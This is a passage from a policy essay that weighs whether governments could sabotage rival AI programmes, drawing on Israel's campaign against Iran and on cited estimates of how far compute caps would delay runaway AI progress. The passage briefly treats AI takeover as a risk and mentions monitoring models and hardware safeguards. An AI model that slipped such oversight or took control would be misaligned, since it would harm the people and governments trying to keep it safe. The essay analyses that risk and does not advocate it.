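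The supply of chips is concentrated as well. According to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories have world-class researchers but are limited by a shortage of computing power. An attack on China's chips would therefore hit its programme where it is weakest. Kaplan's emphasis on algorithms weakens this argument but doesn't defeat it, because researchers also need computing power to improve algorithms.

A government competing over AI might also need only a short campaign, to hold its rival back until its own lead became decisive. Israel had to keep bombing for ten years because Iran could keep sending missiles, and no single month mattered much.

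Whether continuous sabotage is realistic depends on how AI develops. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* contrasts two possibilities. If progress leads to superintelligence, even a narrow lead could be decisive. If AI stays uneven, excellent at mathematics but poor at judgement, and eventually reaches limits, a six-month delay would only be an annoyance, and no government should risk a war to cause one. The argument for sabotage is therefore strongest if superintelligence is close, but the victim would then also have the most reason to fight.

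Another possible purpose is to gain time to make AI safe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists this as a benefit of deterrence, since slower development leaves more time to solve the technical problems. But a short delay is probably not enough. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Larsen and Dean of the AI Futures Project propose capping the share of computing power that companies devote to making models more capable. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would postpone runaway AI progress by about a year, and that this is "most likely insufficient" to prevent AI from taking over. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), their colleague Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years.

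By these estimates, companies could gain a year by reallocating their own computers, and even that would not be enough. Sabotage that gained six months would be a poor substitute. It would also slow only the victim, so an attacker that wanted to make AI safer would have to slow down too.

### What would end the campaign?

Israel never defined what would allow it to end its campaign. A campaign against rival AI projects would need that definition more urgently, because any attack could start a war between nuclear powers.

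The campaign could end with the attacker building superintelligence first. The attacker might then be able to protect itself without sabotage, but its rival would face the domination it had feared. A government that expected this would have strong reason to resist before the campaign succeeded.

The attacks could also stop working, because the attacker would have a few conspicuous targets only as long as dangerous AI needed enormous data centres. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that any regime of AI deterrence will be temporary, since hardware and algorithms will keep improving. If the computing power needed fell sixfold each year, the illustrative rate used above, a project that takes 100,000 chips today would take fewer than 500 in three years. A government could hide that many in an ordinary office building. To keep up, the attacker would have to attack smaller and more ordinary targets,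 much as Israel moved from missile convoys to airports.

The most attractive outcome would be an agreement under which each side could check the other's compliance. Larsen and Dean want governments to use the year their cap would gain to set up a more durable policy. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers whether safeguards built into AI hardware could help states assure each other that their AI work would not threaten anyone's nuclear deterrent or upset the balance of power. If such safeguards worked, a government could reassure its rivals without showing them all its research.

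Sabotage would make such an agreement harder to reach. Each side would have to let inspectors or monitoring devices into places that the other had recently been attacking. Iran suspected that the cameras at Karaj had helped the saboteurs, and Chinese or American officials would probably have similar suspicions. Lifland would first have the United States pause its AI research and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. He would resume development slowly and look for ways to hold China back only if the negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race.

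An attacker could at least state the condition under which it would stop. Pachocki has proposed that AI companies agree not to pass a certain level of capability until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. A government could likewise promise to leave a rival's projects alone as long as they stayed below an agreed level. The rival would have little reason to accept if the attacker kept racing to advance its own AI. Delaney thinks that China would probably provoke an American escalation if it sabotaged American AI while expanding its own, but that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably also accept limits on itself in exchange for an American slowdown. Israel never offered Iran anything comparable, such as limits on Israeli missiles in return for an end to the shipments.
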